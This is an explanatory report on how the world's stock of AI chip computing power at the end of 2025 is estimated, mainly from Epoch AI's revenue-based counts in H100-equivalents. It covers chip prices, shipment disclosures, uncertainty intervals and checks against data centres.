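# The stock of AI accelerator computing power in 2025 and the growth of the GPU market

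## What the stock of AI computing power means and how it is measured

The stock of AI computing power is the combined speed of all the specialised chips for training and running AI models that exist at a given date. The chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the hardware and economics of AI, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Estimates of the stock vary by a factor of two or more depending on the kind of arithmetic measured, the month chosen and whether chips not yet installed are included.

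Forecasters want to know the stock of AI computing power because it limits how much AI the world can run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, could exist by 2050. One of its two methods estimates demand for such systems, use by use. The other estimates supply by projecting the total capacity of AI chips, assuming that some share of it goes to such systems, and converting that share into a number of individuals. Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit in most cases, but comparing the two limits requires an estimate of supply.

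Li and Bye (2026) take a similar approach over a shorter span in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory fitted to AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. They conclude that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) using the most capable models of October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones.

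Knowing the stock also makes other figures easier to interpret, because they can be expressed as a share of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total.

### Operations per second and number formats

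An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. A neural network stores what it has learned as very large grids of numbers, and running one mostly involves multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that all do the same kind of calculation at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor has far fewer but more versatile cores. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators.

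The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, when each number takes up 16 bits.

Chips can do more operations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 follows this rule, with a peak of about 1,980 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, about twice its peak at 16 bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so it is much coarser than a 16-bit number, but neural networks work well with coarse numbers. The formats common in AI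 have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to shrink them further.

A total in FLOP/s without a number format is therefore ambiguous. Take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, the 2025 figure from which Shiller's projection starts:

- At the H100's 16-bit speed, 1.3 × 10^22 ÷ 9.9 × 10^14 comes to about 13 million H100s.
- At its 8-bit speed, 1.3 × 10^22 ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 comes to about 6.6 million.

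Those two lines describe the same state of the world, but a reader who sees "13 million H100s" in one forecast and "6.6 million" in another could easily mistake them for competing estimates.

Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips half the entries in a grid because they are zero. This doubles the figure again. "Dense" speeds assume the chip skips no entries and are a safer basis for a total. Dividing 1.3 × 10^22 by the H100's sparse 8-bit speed would give only 3.3 million chips.

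### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them tells a forecaster little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, converts each model into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The conversion rates for other chips can be calculated by dividing H100e by units in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a January 2026 table that gives both figures for each chip and quarter.

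| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for the Chinese market | 0.15 |

One B200 has as much computing capacity as 17 H20s, so Nvidia's market share depends on whether it is measured in chips or in capacity. By late 2025, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity.

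The world totals for the end of 2025 are about the same in both units. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips, which amounted to roughly 20 million H100e. This is a coincidence: the many weaker chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia's older lines offset the stronger Blackwells. A figure of "20 million" from this period is therefore ambiguous without its unit, and the two totals will diverge as newer chips take over.

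Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands them to be widely used at the major labs, both for training and for inference (running a finished model). If every chip doubles its speed when the number of bits halves, the choice of format doesn't change the ratio between a TPU and an H100. It does affect conversions between H100e and total FLOP/s. Twenty million H100e are about 4 × 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits and 2 × 10^22 at 16.

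### Peak speed and useful work

All these ratings are peak speeds from specification sheets, which the hardware could reach only if software kept every arithmetic unit busy. In practice, the units spend much of their time waiting for data. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on computing power and AI forecasting, lists the reliance on peak speeds among the main weaknesses of FLOP/s as a measure.

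Engineers estimate the wait with what Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes as roofline analysis. A chip's attainable speed is the lower of two ceilings:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can deliver each second. Operational intensity is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it receives.

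In a simplified case, an H100 runs a language model in 8-bit numbers and reads only the model's own stored numbers from memory, at about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Each stored number takes up one byte and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. With a single user, memory therefore limits the chip to 3.35 × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of its peak. Serving many users together raises this limit because each byte fetched is used for all of them, and the chip would reach its peak speed at roughly 300 users. An H100 can thus be almost idle or fully occupied depending on how its operator runs it, but it counts as one H100e in either case.

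Networking also limits performance. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model must keep exchanging intermediate results. When the links between them are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle again.

For most of the past decade, these limits meant that peak speed overstated how much the hardware had improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory bandwidth each took about four years to double, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. On some work, recent chips have improved by more than their peak speeds suggest. The *GPU comparison* from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis compares measured speeds for the older H200 and the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell system built around B300 chips. At three settings for how fast each user receives text, a GB300 chip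 produced about 12, 19 and 17 times as many tokens per second as an H200, although its peak speed is only 2.5 times as high. Some of the difference may come from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, and some from software, but a good part plausibly comes from better memory and the fast links inside the newer system.

Epoch AI rates the B200 and the B300 at the same number of H100e, but estimates that a B200 cost about $37,000 and a B300 about $43,000. Buyers were presumably paying for the B300's extra memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit count leaves out. The same chips can also do more work when configured differently. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of "disaggregated" inference, where one group of GPUs handles the memory-intensive phase of the work and another handles the arithmetic-intensive phase. This raises utilisation considerably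 without changing peak FLOP/s.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) responded with an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. Later in November 2026, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data and found that capacity for running AI agents (agentic inference) had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Each unit of 8-bit capacity had therefore become almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

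That is a large discrepancy for anyone estimating how many agents the world's chips could support. If the two rates diverged by as much for a second year, a forecast based on 8-bit operations alone would be too low by a factor of about three. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, and an index of this kind has to assume a particular workload. A chip's peak rating in operations per second stays the same when its owner changes the software or the model. Epoch AI still considers operations per second the most useful measure, and that seems right for counting hardware rather than what the hardware can accomplish.

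### Stock, additions and chips in operation

A stock is a quantity at a date. Annual additions are the computing power of the accelerators sold or delivered during a year. The two are related by simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock a year earlier + additions during the year − retirements during the year

The stock of computing power is easy to confuse with the computing power sold in a given period, because both are measured in FLOP/s, and "per second" makes the unit sound like a flow. FLOP/s measures the speed of the machines, much as horsepower measures the power of lorries. A fleet's total horsepower is different from the horsepower its owner bought this year. Careful sources also mix up the two. Epoch AI's January 2026 page on chip production begins with the growth of "total available computing capacity", but Epoch AI fitted that trend to the computing power sold in each quarter.

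Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This implies that the stock was about 7 million H100e at the start of the year and that about 13 million were added. Counting only the year's sales would therefore leave out about a third of the stock.

Growth at that pace also makes "the stock in 2025" imprecise unless a date is given. Cumulative sales reached roughly 12 million H100e by the middle of the year and 16 million by the end of September. Estimates for January and December could differ almost threefold, even if they used the same sales data.

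Estimates of the stock also depend on when a chip starts to count. A chip usually first appears as revenue in its seller's accounts, and Nvidia may book that revenue before any data-centre operator has the chip, for instance when it sells to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI aims to count chips in its sales database once they are delivered and ready to install, but the exact point varies between designers because the available evidence does. After delivery, somebody has to mount the chips in racks, connect power, cooling and networking, and test the whole system. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from its hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay is longer when the building is unfinished.

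Nobody publishes a count of the chips in operation, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales up to some months earlier. If chips take one quarter to come online, the operating stock at the end of 2025 equals the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million. Because the industry is growing quickly, that is two-fifths less than the total sold by the end of the year.

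Any company's share of the stock depends on whether the stock counts all chips sold or only those in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 8.5% of all chips sold, just under 11% of the operating stock if chips start running one quarter after sale, and 14% if they take two quarters. The two higher percentages are the fairer comparison because OpenAI's chips were already in operation. For a projection to 2050, chips sold are probably the better base, since nearly all of them will be running within a year. A projection that starts from the operating stock would need to add the backlog of chips sold but not yet running to the next year's sales.

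## How chip sales are turned into a count of computing power

Chip designers report how much money they take in, but they seldom say how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore starts from the money and works towards the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its *AI Chip Sales* database, covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm. For most of them the calculation has four steps:

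1. Estimate what buyers spent on the designer's AI chips in a given period.
2. Split that spending between chip models.
3. Divide each part by the model's average price to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply by the model's rating in H100e.

The last step mostly involves looking up specifications, but the first three need estimates, whose quality depends on what each company discloses. Nvidia discloses the most. It also supplied about two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so an error in its count matters more than an error in any other company's.

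### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves most of it out. Computing brought in $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI subtracts the 1% to 5% of these sums that comes from software and cloud services.

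Nvidia doesn't consistently break this revenue down by chip, but its executives give many details when they discuss quarterly results. They said, for example, that Blackwell brought in about $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the next quarter. The H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, brought in roughly 13% of computing revenue from February 2024 until the US government blocked its export in April 2025. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar chips together, counting H200s with H100s and B100s with B200s.

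The year to January 2025 makes a convenient example. Taking 3% off the $102.3 billion for software and cloud services leaves $99.2 billion for hardware. About $11 billion of that was Blackwell and 13%, or $12.9 billion, was the H20. The remaining $75.3 billion must have come from the H100 and H200. Dividing by Epoch AI's central price estimates gives the number of chips:

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
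|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

Epoch AI's full model treats each uncertain input as a range, draws values from all the ranges many times, and reports the median result. It also spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days so that the results fit calendar quarters. For calendar year 2024, Epoch AI lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.20 million B200s and 0.96 million H20s, close to the figures above. Its B200 count is lower mainly because the fiscal year includes January 2025, when Blackwell sales were rising quickly.

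A chip's share of revenue can be very different from its share of computing power. In the example, the H20 accounts for 13% of revenue and 4% of computing power, while Blackwell accounts for 11% of revenue and 21% of computing power. The total therefore depends on how revenue is split between models, but a moderate error in the split has a limited effect. Moving $5 billion from Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) to Blackwell would raise the year's total computing power by about 5%. If every price were 10% too high, the total would be about 9% too low.

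### What a GPU costs

Prices are the least certain part of the Nvidia estimate. The last flagship AI product for which Nvidia published a list price may have been a server from 2020, and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to give each chip a price range.

Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some reports confuse chips with servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone, so dividing its price by eight overstates the price per chip. Nvidia also sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so its computing revenue includes cases, processors and power supplies. Epoch AI thinks the effect on revenue is modest. A 2023 article put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, which would make the other components less than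 a tenth of that revenue. Dell, Supermicro and other firms assemble most of the remaining servers.

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. For the later years, its ranges are slightly higher than the prices reported in the press, to account for server revenue and for the H200, which costs more because it has more memory.

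The price of a Blackwell chip has to be worked out differently because Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72, called the NVL72. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of the B200 generation cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time, and deducting that share leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. HSBC estimated a lower price of $2.6 million per rack, or about $36,000 per GPU before any deduction for networking. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, which it describes as a "somewhat unprincipled" widening of its best guess.

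The price estimate for the newer B300 is 10% to 20% higher than for the B200. Most of the extra production cost comes from memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, at roughly $15 a gigabyte, so it costs Nvidia about $1,500 more to make. If Nvidia keeps 75% of the selling price as gross margin, the price must rise by four times the extra cost, or $6,000.

### Nvidia's disclosure of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells

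In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the same period.

| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model |
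|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million |

The GPU count is 2% too low, but the computing power is about 7% too low because each missing Blackwell counts as two and a half Hoppers.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU, according to the slide's small print. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a Blackwell package contains two. The price of about $37,000 and the rating of 2.53 H100e are both for the whole package, so the comparable number is 3 million. A forecaster who missed the small print and multiplied 6 million by 2.53 would overcount by 7.6 million H100e, more than a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The same mistake will be possible for some years, because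 Nvidia counts its next generation, Rubin, in the same way.

Counting dies also makes rounding a less likely explanation for the Blackwell gap. Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, too few to round to 6 million. The head of a listed company also has good reason to round sales down.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion, which would buy about 215,000 more Blackwells at the model's average price of about $39,000. That would raise the Blackwell count to 2.75 million and leave half the gap unexplained.

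Blackwells may have sold for less than Epoch AI assumed, but lower prices alone seem unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The model assigns Blackwells about $100 billion of revenue, which is an average of $33,000 each across 3 million GPUs. That is at the bottom of the price range for the B200 and below the range for the B300. A combination of lower prices and misassigned revenue would explain it. Some buyers also chose individual B200s or the weaker B100, which cost less than the versions in NVL72 racks. If these variants were common, the model undercounts the chips but overstates the computing power of each, so its error in H100e is smaller than its error in units.

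Another remark from Nvidia suggests that Epoch AI's count is too low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be about 940,000 GPUs a quarter. Epoch AI estimates about 650,000 Blackwells for the second quarter of 2025 and 890,000 for the third. The weekly rate at one moment is weak evidence of a quarter's shipments, but it fits the higher count better.

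Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue outside China was about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which is hard to round down to 4 million. At about $30,000, it would be 4.2 million. Some of the extra revenue might have come from servers, software or the L40, a lesser data-centre GPU that Epoch AI doesn't count separately. But one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, so the L40 can't explain much. Epoch AI hasn't resolved the discrepancy.

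Epoch AI also used Huang's numbers to set its prices, so the model's closeness to 4 million Hoppers is not independent support for it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the team found a bug in January 2026 that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and pushed the number of Hoppers above what Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions again, and the total hardly changed. Blackwell is a better test, and the model missed that figure by 15%. That is still a good result for a method built on press reports and remarks to investors.

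### Google's chips through Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't say how many TPUs it makes or what they cost. It designs them with Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, and then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Google's purchases are therefore included in Broadcom's revenue, mixed with revenue from other sources.

Broadcom took in $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of its AI revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion, with networking chips making up the rest. Google and Meta were the two main customers. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million that year, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's payments leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

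For 2025, the corresponding figures are $20 billion of AI revenue, including about $13 billion from accelerators. If Google accounted for 90% of the accelerator revenue, it spent roughly $12 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% from 2024 to 2025, and applying the same growth to its 2024 TPU spending gives a similar estimate of $12 billion to $13 billion. This second estimate assumes that TPUs kept a constant share of Google's capital spending.

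Nobody publishes TPU prices either, and Epoch AI builds them up from the cost of the parts. It estimates the cost of the processor die from the price of a silicon wafer and the share of dies that work. To this it adds memory, advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one accelerator), power supply, assembly and testing. For the TPU v7 the sum comes to $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's profit then has to go on top:

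price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%, based on hints from Broadcom's earnings calls and one analyst's estimate. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, a difference of more than 40%. Epoch AI's median price for the v7 is $12,000. *The Information* reported the same figure, one analyst estimated $13,000, and a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

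A $1 billion error in the estimate of Google's spending changes the world total more than three times as much as the same error in Nvidia's Blackwell revenue, because Google pays much less per unit of computing power. A TPU v6e costs about $4,100 and counts as 0.93 H100e, so $1 billion buys about 230,000 H100e. The same amount spent on B200s buys about 68,000 H100e. Both figures leave out the cost of networking.

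The split between TPU models matters even more. Epoch AI bases this split on conversations with experts, who said that TPU factories switch quickly from one model to the next, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. In January 2026, Epoch AI built these faster switches into its model of Google, the world's second-largest designer of AI chips, and lowered its assumed margins for Broadcom. Its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. The estimate of computing power rose so much because a v6e costs about one and a half times as much as the older v5e but has nearly five times the computing power, so the same money buys about three times as much.

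### Amazon and the Trainium2 revision

Amazon builds Trainium chips for its own data centres and rents out time on them. It doesn't sell the chips, so Epoch AI couldn't estimate how many there are by dividing chip revenue by price. Epoch AI had to use another method, and its first estimate was badly wrong.

That estimate rested on two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that the campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips. Anthropic used other Trainium chips elsewhere, and Amazon used some itself. But Amazon's rental revenue had jumped when the campuses opened, so the team reasoned that they had to hold a large share. Half implied a total of about 2.5 million chips, with a plausible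 range of 2 million to 3 million. According to a note in the database, the team was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

On 5 February 2026 Amazon told investors that it had "1.4 million chips landed" and that all of their capacity was taken. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the statement describes early February, not the end of December. These two uncertainties would shift an estimate for the end of 2025 in opposite directions, and Epoch AI uses 1.4 million as its best estimate for that date, plus or minus about 10%. Epoch AI lowered its published figure on 23 March 2026.

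Both parts of the original reasoning contributed to the error. The first estimate included the million chips that Amazon planned to have running in Indiana by the end of the year, but Epoch AI later put the number there at about 714,000, which brought the count for the two campuses to just over a million. The larger mistake was to assume that the two campuses held half of the total, when a million chips out of 1.4 million is nearly three-quarters. Even after Epoch AI rebuilt the calculation with better inputs, the campus method gave a central estimate of 1.9 million, with 1.4 million near the bottom of its 90% interval.

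A more accurate estimate was already available. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on the packaging capacity that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had set aside for Amazon. You et al. cited the forecast but thought it looked too low. Epoch AI's revised figure for deliveries in 2025 is 1.1 million.

The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, less than 4% of the world total, because a Trainium2 has only two-thirds the computing power of an H100. Amazon's total is still somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI doesn't yet count Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025, and because estimates of how many older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. Even a million of these older chips would make up only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's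 chips.

### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD sells its Instinct GPUs much as Nvidia does, but it reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. The company has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that one series, the MI300, passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI fits its quarterly estimates for 2024 to those two figures. It had less information for 2025. For the second quarter, when US export rules and weak demand hurt sales, it estimates that Instinct brought in 25% to 40% of its division's $3.24 billion revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Uncertain prices make the number of chips sold even harder to estimate. The MI325X, for instance, might have sold for between $10,000 and $20,000, since AMD probably gave large discounts on a chip that few customers wanted.

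For Huawei, Epoch AI skips the revenue calculation and combines other analysts' counts. Those counts agree fairly well for 2024, with 400,000 to 450,000 of the Ascend 910B in most accounts, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. They disagree much more about 2025, especially about how many chips were the stronger 910C. Converting each estimate with Epoch AI's ratings, about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, shows how much is at stake:

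| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 0.55 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 0.53 million |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | 350,000 | 350,000 | 0.39 million |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most 0.15 million |

Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is the most detailed. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had relied on imported processor dies and memory until the United States tightened its export controls. Both judgements seem reasonable. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes Bernstein's estimate, so it is narrower than the range of estimates from informed analysts. Epoch AI warns in its data table that the intervals for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled".

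Cambricon is the smallest of the six designers but discloses the most in its accounts. Its annual report for 2025 lists 117,436 units sold. Some were cheap chips for small devices, which brought in 3.39 million yuan at roughly 471 yuan apiece, so there were about 7,200 of them. The other 110,000 or so were the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre accelerator. The chip's speed is uncertain, because published specifications are scarce and inconsistent. At Epoch AI's central rating of 0.26 H100e per chip, the year's sales come to about 29,000 H100e, roughly what Nvidia sold in a day in October 2025.

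### Totals and their uncertainty

The first release of the database put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, adds that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, not counting servers and buildings. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, with over 10 million of it sold that year.

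The two totals differ partly because they cover different periods. Nvidia's accounts available in January ended on 26 October 2025 and Broadcom's on 2 November, so the January data left out most of the year's last quarter. The table Epoch AI generated on 28 January adds up to 18.1 million H100e. Removing the surplus Trainium2 chips subtracts 0.7 million. Extending Nvidia's and Google's October sales rates to the end of December, and assuming AMD's fourth-quarter sales matched its third, adds 2.6 million. The result is almost exactly 20 million, including about 13 million from 2025, so "over 10 million" is a cautious description of the year's sales.

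The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown by designer:

| Designer | H100e sold by end of 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.2 million | 66% | Reported revenue, estimated prices, one shipment disclosure |
| Google | 3.6 million | 18% | Broadcom's revenue and a production-cost model |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% | Partial revenue disclosures |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 6% | One disclosure of chip numbers |
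| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | Other analysts' counts |
| Cambricon | 0.04 million | 0.2% | Reported unit sales |

The count omits smaller designers and most chips sold before 2022, and it does not subtract chips that have since failed or gone out of use.

Most of the 90% intervals for a single chip in a single quarter span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI. For the third quarter of 2025, the B300's interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. The TPU v7's runs from 24,000 to 78,000, a factor of more than three, because production was just starting and outsiders didn't know how quickly. The MI325X's spans more than a factor of four. The January table gave no interval for Trainium2, although an interval was more necessary for it than for any other chip.

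The right width of the interval for the world total depends on whether the errors cancel out. If Epoch AI assigns a TPU to the wrong quarter, the yearly total stays about right, but a wrong price doesn't cancel out because it distorts every quarter in which the chip was on sale.

Correcting Nvidia's figures to match its own disclosure would raise the world total by about 0.9 million H100e, or 4%. If Google's true total were one and a half times the estimate, that would add 1.8 million. The same error for AMD, Amazon and Huawei together would add another 1.5 million. If all these errors ran in the same direction, the total would be about 24 million, roughly a fifth above the estimate. The 20 million figure is therefore probably much more reliable than the factor of two for individual chips suggests, as long as Nvidia's revenue and shipment figures are sound.

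Epoch AI considers its Nvidia estimate the most certain and its Trainium estimate the least. The Trainium ranking fit the evidence better before Amazon's disclosure than it does now. Google's is now arguably the weakest of the large estimates. It accounts for nearly a fifth of the total, depends on an undisclosed margin and mix of chip models, and can't be checked against disclosed shipments.

Google's share of new sales is also becoming more important. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, published in November 2026, Josh You estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e. That three-month total is nearly as much as the January table shows for Google from the start of 2025 to early November. Epoch AI's overview of its current data, *AI chips*, lists the latest update to the sales database as 24 November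 2026, later in the month than You's estimate.

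## Checks against data centres, company fleets and power use

The accuracy of a chip count based on revenue depends on the prices and profit margins used to calculate it. The count can be tested against the chips found in data centres, the fleets of the companies that use them, and the electricity they need. Outsiders can find only some of the chips, so most of these checks give a minimum. They can show that the sales-based count is too low, but they would reveal an overcount only if it were very large.

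### Surveying the buildings

The simplest surveys collect owners' announcements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from the start of 2019 to early 2025, using public data. It includes systems that were on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. The main sources were company announcements and the Top500, a supercomputer ranking based on voluntary entries.

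The team estimated that its list held 10% to 20% of the capacity of all such systems, and about 10% of the computing power of all AI chips made by then. Later figures fit that estimate. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives regional totals from Epoch AI's list for July 2025, which add up to 2.0 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. That equals about 2.1 million H100s, or 17% of the 12 million H100e sold by the middle of 2025.

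Announcements are a worse guide to the newest chips than to older ones. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Hopper GPUs and about 120,000 Blackwells in publicly known clusters that were running by July 2026. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, so the index covers about 12% of the Hoppers and 4% of the Blackwells. The index also lists about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre near Memphis, as still being installed, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the first 110,000 were running by October 2025.

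Researchers can trace many more chips using satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites. By 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Large AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above because they have cooling units around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Local permits add detail. For example, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application gives their number and capacity.

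Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw at once. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as power supplies and lighting. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from these figures. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same amount.

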